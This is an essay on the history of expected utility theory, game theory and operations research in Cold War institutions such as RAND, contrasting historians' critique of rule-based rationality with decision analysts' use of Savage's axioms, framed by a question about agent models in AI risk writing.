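# Cold War rational choice theory and the agent models used in thinking about AI risk

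## Expected utility, game theory and the institutions that used them, 1944–1960

Rational choice theory is a family of mathematical models of decision-making. In its standard form, an agent (a person, a firm, a state or a machine) ranks the possible outcomes of its actions consistently, gives each a probability, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the modern version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Over the next fifteen years or so, mathematicians, economists and strategists in the United States developed it, often with military money. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) later used much the same model of an agent to describe their machines, as did many writers on the dangers of AI.

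### The axioms and the theorem

A ranking alone carries little information. If someone prefers a month's holiday to a week's, and a week's to none, the week might be nearly as good as the month or barely better than nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured such gaps by asking about lotteries, an idea that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had put forward in 1926. Write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ~ B when the agent is indifferent between them, and pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C may themselves be lotteries. The theory puts four conditions, the axioms, on the agent's preferences:

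- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison does not change it. For any C and any p above 0 and below 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

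Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to have no view about them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates independence with someone who prefers an apple to a banana. That person should also prefer a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to a flip of the same coin for a banana or chocolate, whatever the coin's bias. Some people think continuity is plainly wrong because they would not accept any chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

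Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that an agent's preferences obey the four axioms if and only if some function u, which gives each outcome a number, represents them in the following sense. For a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, let

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Then A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The function u is the agent's utility function, and it is unique except for its unit and zero point, like a temperature scale. If u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

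The list of four axioms is later than the book. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern published their proof only in the second edition, in 1947, and that economists took about a decade to sort out what the theory meant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state the independence axiom in the first edition. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) credit it to the mathematician John Nash and the economist Jacob Marschak, who seem to have reached it separately. Critics have since challenged each axiom as a requirement of rationality, but the theorem itself is not in dispute.

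### A worked example

Let A be the month's holiday, B the week's holiday and C no holiday. We can choose any values for the two ends of the scale, as long as A's is higher, so we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. We then offer the agent a choice between B for sure and a lottery between A and C, and raise the probability of A until the agent is indifferent. Suppose that happens at 70%. Then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

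This answer determines others. Suppose the agent can have either a 40% chance of A (the month's holiday) or a 50% chance of B (the week's), with C (no holiday) otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 and 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35, so an agent who obeys the axioms must choose the 40% chance of A. This follows from independence. The agent finds B exactly as good as a 70% chance of A, so a 50% chance of B is as good as a 50% chance of a 70% chance of A, which is a 35% chance of A, and a 40% chance of the same prize is better. A different scale gives the same order. With u(A) = 5 and u(C) = 1, u(B) is 3.8, and the two lotteries have expected utilities of 2.6 and 2.4.

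For von Neumann and Morgenstern, as Fishburn explains, the sum halfway in utility between $0 and $100 is the sum that a person finds exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In the older tradition that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, utility measured something like strength of feeling, and the halfway sum was the sum x at which a person's preference for $100 over x was as strong as the preference for x over $0. The two sums can differ, and the newer theory uses only the first, so the 0.7 does not mean that the week brings 70% of the month's pleasure.

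A utility function summarizes preferences that the agent already has and gives no guidance on what to want. Someone who ranks having no holiday first and the month last can satisfy the axioms, and so can someone who cares only about other people's holidays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. The theorem requires only that the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, not that the agent does any arithmetic.

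The theorem covers only lotteries with known odds, which mattered a good deal to military planners because the odds in war are unknown. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage addressed this with subjective probability, a person's degree of belief as revealed by the bets they would accept. If you would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, you must think heads more likely. Using a different and longer set of axioms, Savage derived both a utility function and a probability for every event from preferences alone.

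### Games

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted numerical utilities largely because their main subject was games, in which each player's result depends on what the others do. They needed a unit for winnings and losses that they could sensibly average. The simplest case is the two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In this one, Row and Column choose at the same moment, and the numbers are Row's gains:

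| | Column plays first column | Column plays second column |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first row | 3 | −1 |
| Row plays second row | −2 | 1 |

A cautious player can use minimax, which means choosing the move whose worst possible result is best. Row's worst result is −1 in the first row and −2 in the second, so Row picks the first. Column loses at most 3 in the first column and at most 1 in the second, so Column picks the second. But if Row expects this, Row does better by switching to the second row. Column then does better by switching to the first column. Row then does better by switching back, and so does Column, so no pair of fixed moves is stable.

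The solution is to randomize. Suppose Row plays the first row with probability p. Row then gains 3p − 2(1−p) = 5p − 2 on average against the first column, and −p + (1−p) = 1 − 2p against the second. The first average rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Setting 5p − 2 = 1 − 2p gives p = 3/7, and Row then gains 1/7 on average whatever Column does. Column can hold Row to that average by playing the first column with probability 2/7. Game theorists call such a randomized plan a mixed strategy and the 1/7 the value of the game. Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that every two-person zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a value in this sense.

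Few real conflicts are zero-sum, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how much changes when the players have some interests in common. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's:

| | Column stays silent | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Row stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row confesses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

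If Column stays silent, Row gets 5 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If Column confesses, Row gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Row therefore does better to confess in either case, and so does Column. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying silent. The same dilemma arises for any payoffs where T > R > P > S, with T the payoff for confessing alone, R for joint silence, P for joint confession and S for staying silent alone.

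Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, tried a game of this form in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to reach what game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by switching alone. In this game, that means both players confess. The colleagues did not settle into it. Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, objected that a hundred linked rounds do not test what is rational in a single round, and that people could hardly be expected to reason backwards through so long a game. The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker made up the prison story for an audience of psychologists, and the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957.

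### Operations research, linear programming and their sponsors

Operations research is the mathematical study of how to run military or business operations. It began in the Second World War and was soon linked to utility theory. In 1945 the mathematician Warren Weaver, who directed the wartime Applied Mathematics Panel in the United States, proposed an index of "military worth" to measure the gains and losses from an operation. He referred readers to von Neumann and Morgenstern for the general idea, as Weintraub recounts in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (2016), a review of two histories of the period.

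When wartime budgets ended, the armed services had to choose between programs, and linear programming was one of the tools they used. It finds the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity, such as total cost, under linear constraints, such as limits on the number of aircraft and crews. "Programming" here means planning, and the word is older than computer programming (Beame, *Linear Programming*). George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the Air Force, formulated the model in June 1947 and added the simplex algorithm in August. The algorithm moves from one corner of the set of possible plans to a better neighboring corner until no neighbor is better. Project SCOOP, an Air Force group, used this style of planning to work out what resources the Berlin airlift needed to meet its targets.

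Zero-sum games can also be written as linear programs. Solving the game with value 1/7, for example, means finding the largest v for which some probability p satisfies both 5p − 2 ≥ v and 1 − 2p ≥ v. Weintraub, following the historian Paul Erickson, describes how military-funded mathematicians came to treat such games as a branch of optimization. This changed the meaning of game theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had offered as an alternative to the optimization they saw in the economics of their day.

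RAND, short for "research and development", was the best-known institution doing this work. The Army Air Forces set it up under a contract with Douglas Aircraft, in 1946 according to RAND's *Our History* and in December 1945 according to *RAND Corporation*, published by the operations research society INFORMS. Its first study was about satellites. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948, with $1 million in operating funds from a Ford Foundation loan and a bank loan that the foundation guaranteed, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. RAND's mathematicians modeled duels between aircraft, fighters chasing bombers, and submarines hunting submarines. By the 1960s RAND had shifted its main focus from game theory to systems analysis, which compared whole weapons programs by cost and effect.

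The Office of Naval Research paid for much of the research at universities. Mina Rees, the mathematician who designed its mathematics program, brought in Tucker and Richard Bellman. Tucker's Princeton seminar trained Nash and several other leading game theorists, and Bellman later developed dynamic programming. The Cowles Commission, a group of mathematical economists based at the University of Chicago from 1939 to 1955, worked with RAND on a 1949 conference about linear programming and resource allocation.

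At least for expected utility, this government-funded tradition and the free-market economists of the Chicago school seem less separate than Foka-Kavalieraki (2025) claims in *A Tale of Two Rationalities*, which finds no connection between them. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, counts Savage and Milton Friedman, both at Chicago, among the theory's early supporters, alongside Marschak of the Cowles Commission. Paul Samuelson of MIT began as a severe critic. From the early 1950s, the theory dominated economists' work on risky choice for about four decades.

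### The question about AI

Erickson sees game theory as a loose cluster of axioms, notations and techniques, which different groups took up for different purposes. If that is right, other fields could borrow the parts separately. Some AI researchers have openly borrowed the axioms. Bowling and colleagues take von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, add a fifth about time, and work out exactly when a goal can be expressed as a reward signal for a machine to maximize. Writers on AI risk often go further and treat a highly capable machine as a utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

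The theory starts from preferences and a list of options, and does not explain where either comes from. Historians who call the period's formal, rule-based thinking "Cold War rationality" argue that it also left out judgment, which means weighing a particular case when no rule settles the answer. Did writers on AI risk take their model of the agent from this tradition, and did they take over its omissions as well?

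## The historians' case: rules took the place of judgment

The label "Cold War rationality" comes from a working group of six scholars, most of them historians. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin, which hosted the group, describes Cold War rationality as a loose mix of game theory, operations research, nuclear strategy and other fields that flourished in the United States from 1945 to the early 1980s. The group's book, *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues, 2013), argues that reason had traditionally included judgment, and that calculation was considered one of the mind's lesser tasks. After 1945, according to the book, American social scientists came to see rationality as a finite set of rules that any person or machine could apply.

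Erickson and colleagues claim that the Cold War rationalists did more than add formal rules to judgment and use both. They made rule-following their ideal of rationality, so that anything left to judgment looked like a gap to fill. The historians call this an assumption that the rationalists shared but rarely examined, and they stress that these people never formed a school. Herbert Simon, for example, objected to the economists' insistence on optimal choice, and the strategist Thomas Schelling doubted that zero-sum games were much use for modeling conflict. The historians claim much less about whether rules replaced judgment in actual decisions, and they often describe analysts struggling to make their rules work.

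One of their examples is Merrill Flood, who had tried out the prisoner's dilemma at RAND. In 1952 Flood asked his three teenage children to bid for a babysitting job, which would go to the lowest bidder. The children could form a coalition and share the gains, but after a week they had not agreed on one. The winning bid was ninety cents, which was grossly irrational by the payoff matrix that Flood then worked out. He compared the mistake to that of nations that stay at war because they cannot compromise. By this time he doubted that game theory applied to much beyond parlor games. But according to Erickson and colleagues, neither Flood nor the other RAND analysts ever doubted that rationality consisted of rules.

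### How calculation lost its standing

Game theorists could point to distinguished predecessors. In December 1971 Morgenstern wrote to a colleague in Princeton's philosophy department to ask for the source of a passage in which Leibniz imagines settling disputes by calculation. Immanuel Kant had suggested gauging a belief by the bet a person would accept on it, much as Savage did later. Someone might be sure enough to stake one ducat but not ten. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out how small a citizen's risk of false conviction must be by comparing it to the danger of sailing from Dover to Calais in calm weather, which anyone would accept without hesitation. Erickson and colleagues argue that such ideas form a coherent tradition only in hindsight. Before the mid-twentieth century, people often defined reason by contrast with mechanical rule-following, and even Condorcet's calculation depended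 on judging that a sea crossing was the right comparison.

Daston told Desai-Geller in *What Are Rules For?* that her later book *Rules* grew out of the working group. The book distinguishes "thick" rules, which leave room for discretion in unforeseen cases, from "thin" ones, which presuppose a stable world and leave little. Algorithms are the typical thin rules. In an older sense, a rule could also be a model to emulate, and whoever followed it had to decide which of its features mattered in a new case. Daston does not think that history runs in one direction from thick to thin. Thin rules work where infrastructure and political will keep conditions predictable, and the pandemic showed how quickly those conditions can end.

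*Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston 2017) describes how calculation lost its prestige as managers learned to divide it up. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to compute some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. Prony had read Adam Smith on the pin factory and organized the work the same way. A few eminent mathematicians chose the general formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned these into long series of additions and subtractions, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the sums. The English mathematician Charles Babbage later suggested that a machine could replace the workers who did the sums. He took this as a sign that computation needs little intelligence, not that the machine was intelligent.

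Observatories also hired people to calculate. Edwin Dunkin started as a "computer" at Greenwich in August 1838, aged seventeen. He worked from eight in the morning to eight at night, filling in printed forms that divided the calculation into steps. By the late nineteenth century, observatories were hiring educated women, whom directors described as half as expensive and twice as conscientious.

For Daston, the most important people in Prony's scheme were the seven or eight in the middle, who broke the formulas into steps. The scheme left the workers at the bottom with almost nothing to decide, but it depended heavily on the people who wrote their instructions. The same is true of later military planning.

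### The algorithm as a standard

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, like long division, that gives the same result to everyone who follows it correctly. One of the most comprehensive mathematical dictionaries of the mid-nineteenth century had no entry for the word. By the early twentieth century, logicians had made algorithms a model for the foundations of all mathematical proof. The Russian mathematician A. A. Markov later required that an algorithm's instructions leave nothing to arbitrary choice, work for a range of starting data, and reach the desired result when the data are suitable.

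Erickson and colleagues argue that Cold War analysts wanted these same qualities in decisions. They quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, for whom a solution to a game was "a complete set of rules of behavior in all conceivable situations". Jacob Marschak of the Cowles Commission wanted to add rules for decisions to those of logic and arithmetic, and defined rational behavior as behavior that follows the rules.

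These passages are good evidence about the ideal, but the historians stretch the word "algorithmic" when they also apply it to the consistency conditions on utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms exclude some combinations of preferences and leave the rest to the agent. They fail Markov's test because they do not lead from data to a choice. The simplex algorithm fits the historians' description much better because it does produce an answer.

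### The Berlin airlift and Project SCOOP

The historians' main case of planning by algorithm comes from the Air Force. From June 1948 to May 1949, the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, where about 2.5 million people lived, according to Invention & Technology's *Out Of Thin Air*. The city needed roughly 5,000 tons of supplies a day, more than two-thirds of it coal and gasoline. A teaching example by Wang (2013), with invented numbers, shows how a planner can turn such a task into a linear program. The planner must deliver 1,500 tons of food and 3,500 tons of coal with these aircraft:

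| Aircraft type | Tons carried | Cost | Number available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 22 |
| 3 | 150 | 1,200 | 10 |

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the numbers of each type that fly. Any type can carry either cargo, so the planner must minimize 1,000x₁ + 2,000x₂ + 1,200x₃ while keeping 100x₁ + 200x₂ + 150x₃ at or above 5,000 and staying within the limit for each type. Type 3 costs 8 per ton and the others cost 10, so the planner should use all ten aircraft of type 3, which carry the 1,500 tons of food for 12,000. Carrying the coal then costs 35,000, for instance with seventeen aircraft of type 2 and one of type 1. The total of 47,000 is the lowest possible. A clerk or a computer can do this calculation, but someone has to decide beforehand how much coal a city needs and what counts as a cost.

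The Air Force had set up Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs) in June 1947, a year before the blockade, with George Dantzig as its chief mathematician. *Programming of Interdependent Activities* (Dantzig and Wood, 1949) already discussed using electronic computers to work out plans quickly. The airlift took 14% of the Air Force budget. As Weintraub recounts from the historians' book, that expense strengthened the Air Force comptroller's case for mechanizing planning.

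Wang's claim that linear programming optimized the airlift seems doubtful. According to Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, SCOOP did not have enough computing power in the late 1940s to fully use Dantzig's methods. The team instead used what it called a triangular procedure. Senior officials supplied a war plan, from which the team calculated what the Air Force would have to do, then the bombs, fuel, spare parts and personnel required, and finally what the US economy would have to produce. Each step used only results from earlier steps, so nobody had to solve all the equations at once. The procedure imitated the chain of command, and its plans were workable but not optimal. INFORMS News (2007) reports that in June 1952 the Air Force received a UNIVAC computer that could solve problems with 250 equations and 500 variables. A year later, amid budget cuts, Secretary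 of Defense Charles Wilson closed SCOOP out of hostility to anything that looked like planning the American economy.

The best evidence that researchers wanted rules to take over actual decisions comes from a smaller project. A team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, funded by the Office of Naval Research, studied a paint factory that regularly made about 1,500 items. According to Klein, the team's rules for production and workforce size had to be simple enough for a middle manager to set up in a few hours with a desk calculator. Someone with no mathematical training could then update them in five minutes a month. The aim was to replace managers' informal judgment and run the factory more smoothly and cheaply, but the rules covered only a narrow, repetitive question with measurable costs.

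### Small groups and nuclear crises

The Harvard social scientist Robert Freed Bales tried to do something similar for conversation. Van Dongen (2014), reviewing the historians' book in *The historical contingency of rationality*, calls this a very awkward manifestation of Cold War rationality. Bales put a few people, typically three or four, in a room full of recording devices while observers assigned each bit of interaction to one of twelve categories, such as "Agrees", "Gives Opinion" and "Shows Tension". He thought the twelve covered every logical possibility, and that all small groups pass through the same phases of orientation, evaluation and control. The Air Force paid him to work at RAND on standardizing how it processed information. He believed the scheme could even model air defense, from watching the skies to identifying enemy aircraft and managing the response.

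The scheme looks less mechanical when we consider the observer, who still had to decide whether a remark showed tension or merely expressed an opinion. Much of the judgment had therefore moved from the group to the person scoring it.

The strategist Herman Kahn took the ideal furthest. Erickson and colleagues say he believed that the core principles of rational choice theory could explain everything about nuclear war. Strategists often compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve first, but if neither swerves, both get their worst outcome. The historians use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show how this thinking shaped discussion of whether to use nuclear weapons.

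The psychologist Charles Osgood answered Kahn with a plan for reducing tension through gradual, reciprocated steps. Kahn, as Weintraub summarizes the book, thought the central problem was making deterrence credible, while Osgood thought it was that human minds do not work with the seamless rationality Kahn assumed. Yet even critics tended to keep the formal standard. Van Dongen notes that Cold War researchers introduced ideas such as groupthink, but treated the behavior they described as an aberration that showed where people needed correcting. This supports the historians' claim about the ideal better than anything Kahn wrote, because these researchers kept the standard even though they knew that nobody met it.

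The consensus began to break up in the mid-1970s. The Max Planck Institute points to détente, which made the nuclear standoff less frightening, and to the American defeat in Vietnam, which discredited the "action intellectuals" who had promised victory. Psychologists, following Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, cataloged the ways people depart from the formal rules. In the 1980s, according to van Dongen, scholars began to accept that logic and algorithms need not be the only standards of good reasoning. Funding for the human sciences also dried up. The techniques survived, but their users now talked mostly to specialists in their own fields.

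### An agent that need not understand

The political theorist S. M. Amadae thinks this rationality never faded. *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003) traces rational choice theory from RAND into economics and political science, and *Prisoners of Reason* (2016) follows game theory from nuclear strategy into ideas about markets and government. *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (2018) makes the argument about machines most directly. A computable procedure has finitely many precise instructions, always gives the same result in a limited number of steps, and requires no understanding to carry out. If rational choice is a procedure of this kind, then people, companies and computers can all be rational in the same sense.

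Amadae connects this to nuclear policy through a puzzle about threats. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a country holds its weapons in reserve to answer a nuclear attack. But once an attack has come, retaliation would kill millions of people and achieve nothing, so an agent who looks only at consequences would not retaliate. An enemy who knows this has no reason to believe the threat to retaliate.

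The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle has the same structure. Someone who can read intentions offers you a million dollars if you intend, today, to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. By tomorrow, drinking the toxin can't affect whether you get the money, so you will have no reason to drink it. If you can foresee this today, it is hard to see how you could really intend to drink it.

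Amadae argues that strategists who reasoned this way concluded that a nuclear threat is credible only if the country prepares to fight and win at every level of conflict. Critics call this posture NUTS, for "nuclear utilization targeting selection". In Amadae's view, it had prevailed by 1980 and still governs US policy. The posture makes little sense to the citizens it is supposed to protect, but people can follow a computable rule without understanding it. Amadae therefore claims that rules displaced judgment in practice as well as in theory, even in the command of nuclear weapons.

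The step from game theory to NUTS is the weakest part of the argument. Amadae names three experts in game theory, Schelling, Robert Jervis and Steven Brams, who favored a more restrained posture, so the theory cannot have dictated the aggressive one. Amadae also allows that domestic politics and the weapons industry may have played a part. The claim that the theory allows for only individualistic competition goes beyond the axioms, since even someone who cares only about other people can satisfy them. The point about understanding is much stronger, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about the pattern of an agent's preferences and holds whether or not the agent understands what it is choosing between.

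The historian of economics Philip Mirowski had made a related case in *Machine Dreams* (2002), arguing that postwar economists, influenced by von Neumann and military funding, came to picture the economic agent as an information processor, much like a computer. Amadae quotes his remark that computers have made it commonplace to believe "the mind is nothing more than a machine". Mirowski's claim, like that of Erickson and colleagues, is mainly about the ideal, in his case how economists describe agents, and people may still decide as they always did.

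### Why the ideal caught on

Van Dongen admires the historians' book but finds that it explains the fall of Cold War rationality better than its rise. Erickson and colleagues mention mathematical logic, computers, subjective probability and the growth of bureaucracies, but say that neither logic nor computers is a sufficient explanation. Van Dongen thinks they leave largely unexplained why people expected methods like game theory to work almost everywhere when the successful uses were so few.

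Van Dongen suggests that officials liked the conclusions. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted openness about nuclear knowledge and negotiation, and by 1950 he had lost all access to political leaders. Von Neumann chaired a committee that recommended long-range nuclear missiles in 1954, and he received the Medal of Freedom two years later. Neither man could offer anything close to a proof, so officials probably cared more about what each recommended than how he reasoned. Van Dongen presents this as a hypothesis, and two careers are thin evidence for it.

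Daston later gave Desai-Geller a more specific explanation. In the nuclear standoff, each side had to be able to foresee how the other would respond to every move, which called for rules that were transparent, predictable and automatic. This explanation fits threats of retaliation well, but not zero-sum games like the one in the previous section, where the best plan is to randomize so that the opponent cannot predict the next move. It also does little to explain the use of rules in paint factories. Funding may account for more of the spread of rules, since the armed forces paid for a good deal of research unrelated to deterrence.

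## The decision analysts' case: the axioms help people judge

Decision analysts, who applied expected utility to business and government decisions, described their work quite differently from the historians. In the overview *Decision Analysis*, Keeney calls the method "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex to solve by common sense alone. An analyst asks the decision maker to list the options and to give the probability and utility of each possible result. The analyst then uses the theory to check whether these answers are consistent and to work out which option they favor. On this view the theory's rules cannot replace judgment, because they need the decision maker's judgments as inputs.

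### Savage's theory

The theory behind the practice is mainly Leonard Savage's. He wrote it partly with money from the Office of Naval Research, and thanked Merrill Flood for criticism and encouragement, so he was close to the people the historians describe. *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972) begins with states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that includes everything relevant, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act attaches a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten:

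| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, the table needs four states instead of two. Consequences need not involve money. Savage mentions health, the well-being of others and the will of God.

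Savage states seven postulates about a person's preferences among acts. The first combines completeness and transitivity, and the second expresses the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican candidate will win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat will win, he should buy it without knowing who will win. More formally, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event B fails to occur, a person's preference between them should depend only on what happens if B occurs. The principle closely resembles the independence axiom but does not require known probabilities. Savage trusted it enough to revise his own preferences when the economist Maurice Allais showed that they violated it.

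Savage infers which events a person thinks more likely from the bets they prefer. This works only if the person would bet on the same event whether the prize were a penny or a thousand dollars, so another postulate requires that. We can turn the ranking into numbers by comparing an event with a lottery. If someone would rather bet on rain than on 30 tickets out of 100, but would rather bet on 31 tickets than on rain, their probability of rain is between 30% and 31%. A lottery with more tickets narrows the range.

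Once every event has a probability, each act amounts to a lottery, so Savage could derive utility much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had. The person prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated with their own probabilities instead of known odds.

Savage thought the postulates made a crude theory of how people behave. He mainly wanted to use them as he used logic, "to police my own decisions for consistency". *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, a review of the field, likewise describes normative models as based on axioms that people accept as logical guidance.

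One of Savage's examples shows that the theory can reveal a conflict between beliefs without settling which one to give up. Someone thinks that all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also that getting four or five heads is more likely than getting heads on the first two tosses. These beliefs conflict because only 6 of the 32 results have four or five heads, while 8 begin with two heads. Most people would give up the second belief, but the theory doesn't require them to. Savage considered this a shortcoming, though he pointed out that logic has it too. He also accepted that two reasonable people with the same evidence may assign different probabilities.

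Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that physicists accept some inconsistency. They keep both quantum theory and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. Savage's postulates, by contrast, require consistency but do not require accuracy. Binmore sees their value in a process that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described in 1957, in which people make snap judgments, check them for consistency, and revise them until they fit together. An inconsistency gives them a reason to distrust their gut feelings and think harder. This is a sensible use of the axioms, but the beliefs a person ends up with can still be wrong even though they are consistent.

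### Small worlds

In Savage's model, a series of choices counts as one decision about a whole plan. He summed this up with the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to its extreme, looking before you leap would mean deciding today how to act for the rest of your life, in every detail and for every way the world might turn out. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

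Leonard Savage's solution was to reduce a problem to a small world, in which the person can list all the relevant states and consequences beforehand. He could not give rules for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice "may be a matter of judgment and experience". His son Sam Savage repeats the restriction in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), which discusses a book critical of the axiomatic approach. Binmore complains that later theorists ignored the restriction and treated the theory as the only rational way to decide anything. But Binmore slightly overstates Leonard Savage's own position. Savage ridiculed only the demand to plan everything at once, and he still hoped that small decisions would follow the same logic as a single decision covering everything.

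In this passage, Savage holds that people must use judgment before his postulates can apply, and he doubts that anyone could ever replace that step with a complete set of principles. His view does not fit well with the historians' claim that Cold War rationalists saw judgment as a gap to fill.

He also found a way in which a small world can mislead. A man named Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan, buy a convertible, or keep his thousand dollars. In the small world, each choice has one certain consequence. But the convertible is worth much more to him if he gets a long vacation somewhere warm, so owning it is a gamble in the larger world.

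In a simple example with invented numbers, Jones thinks a sunny summer and a rainy one are equally likely. The convertible would add 3 units of utility if the summer is sunny and 1 if it is rainy, for an average of 2. We offer him the car if he guesses the weather correctly. A bet on sun is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 to him, the same as a 75% chance of winning the car in an ordinary lottery. If we treat the car as a fixed prize, we would infer from his choices that he gives sun a probability of 75%, when he actually gives it 50%. Savage proved that someone's choices in a small world can satisfy every postulate and still imply the wrong probabilities. He thought people were unlikely to be fooled like this in practice, but he could not find a usable test for it, which he called "ground for caution".

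### From statistics to decision analysis

Savage wrote *The Foundations of Statistics* to justify the standard methods of statistics. In the preface to the second edition, written in 1971, he admitted that he had failed and listed minimax rules among the methods he now considered ill-founded. By then others had found a more practical use for subjective probability.

At Harvard Business School, Robert Schlaifer had worked out similar ideas for managers without knowing Savage's work. Savage later described them as "more down to earth and less spellbound by tradition" than his own. Schlaifer and Raiffa published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961, which gave convenient formulas for revising probabilities in light of new data. In his memoir *Decision Analysis* (2002), Raiffa credits a student, Jack Grayson, with changing his outlook. Grayson's dissertation on how oil and gas operators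 decide where to drill convinced Raiffa that statistical decision theory was "too confining", and he began to think of himself as a "managerial economist".

Ronald Howard coined the name "decision analysis". He was an engineer who had studied at MIT under Philip Morse, who led the first American operations research group in the Second World War. OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute by four of his colleagues and former students, recounts that a participant in a seminar Howard was teaching at General Electric asked whether the material could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard replied "Of course", then spent the night wondering how. He used the name in a 1966 paper.

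That year the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) set up a Decision Analysis Group under James Matheson, with Howard as its main academic member. The members thought of it as a "teaching hospital" for the field. In one study for the US government, they analyzed whether to seed hurricanes to make them less destructive. They also ran workshops with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how to reduce bias when asking people for probabilities. The psychologists' findings helped undermine the older confidence in formal rationality, but the analysts could use them to get better answers from their clients.

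### A drilling decision

Suppose an oil company can drill a well for $30,000, and its geologist thinks there is a 20% chance of finding oil worth $200,000. Drilling earns an average of 0.2 × $200,000 − $30,000 = $10,000. Not drilling earns nothing, so a company that cares only about its average profit should drill.

Now suppose someone could tell the company beforehand whether there is oil. The company would drill only if there was, and would make 170 in those cases, so its average profit would be 0.2 × 170 = 34. It can expect 10 without the information, so the information is worth at most 34 − 10 = 24. Decision analysts call this the value of perfect information, and no test of the site can be worth more.

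A real test will be worth less. If a seismic survey comes out positive for 90% of sites with oil and 20% of dry ones, the chance of a positive result is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. The probability of oil is then 0.18/0.34, or about 53%, after a positive result and 0.02/0.66, or about 3%, after a negative one, so the company should drill only if the result is positive. The average profit with the survey is 0.18 × 200 − 0.34 × 30 = 25.8, so the survey is worth 15.8. If it costs 20, the company should drill without it.

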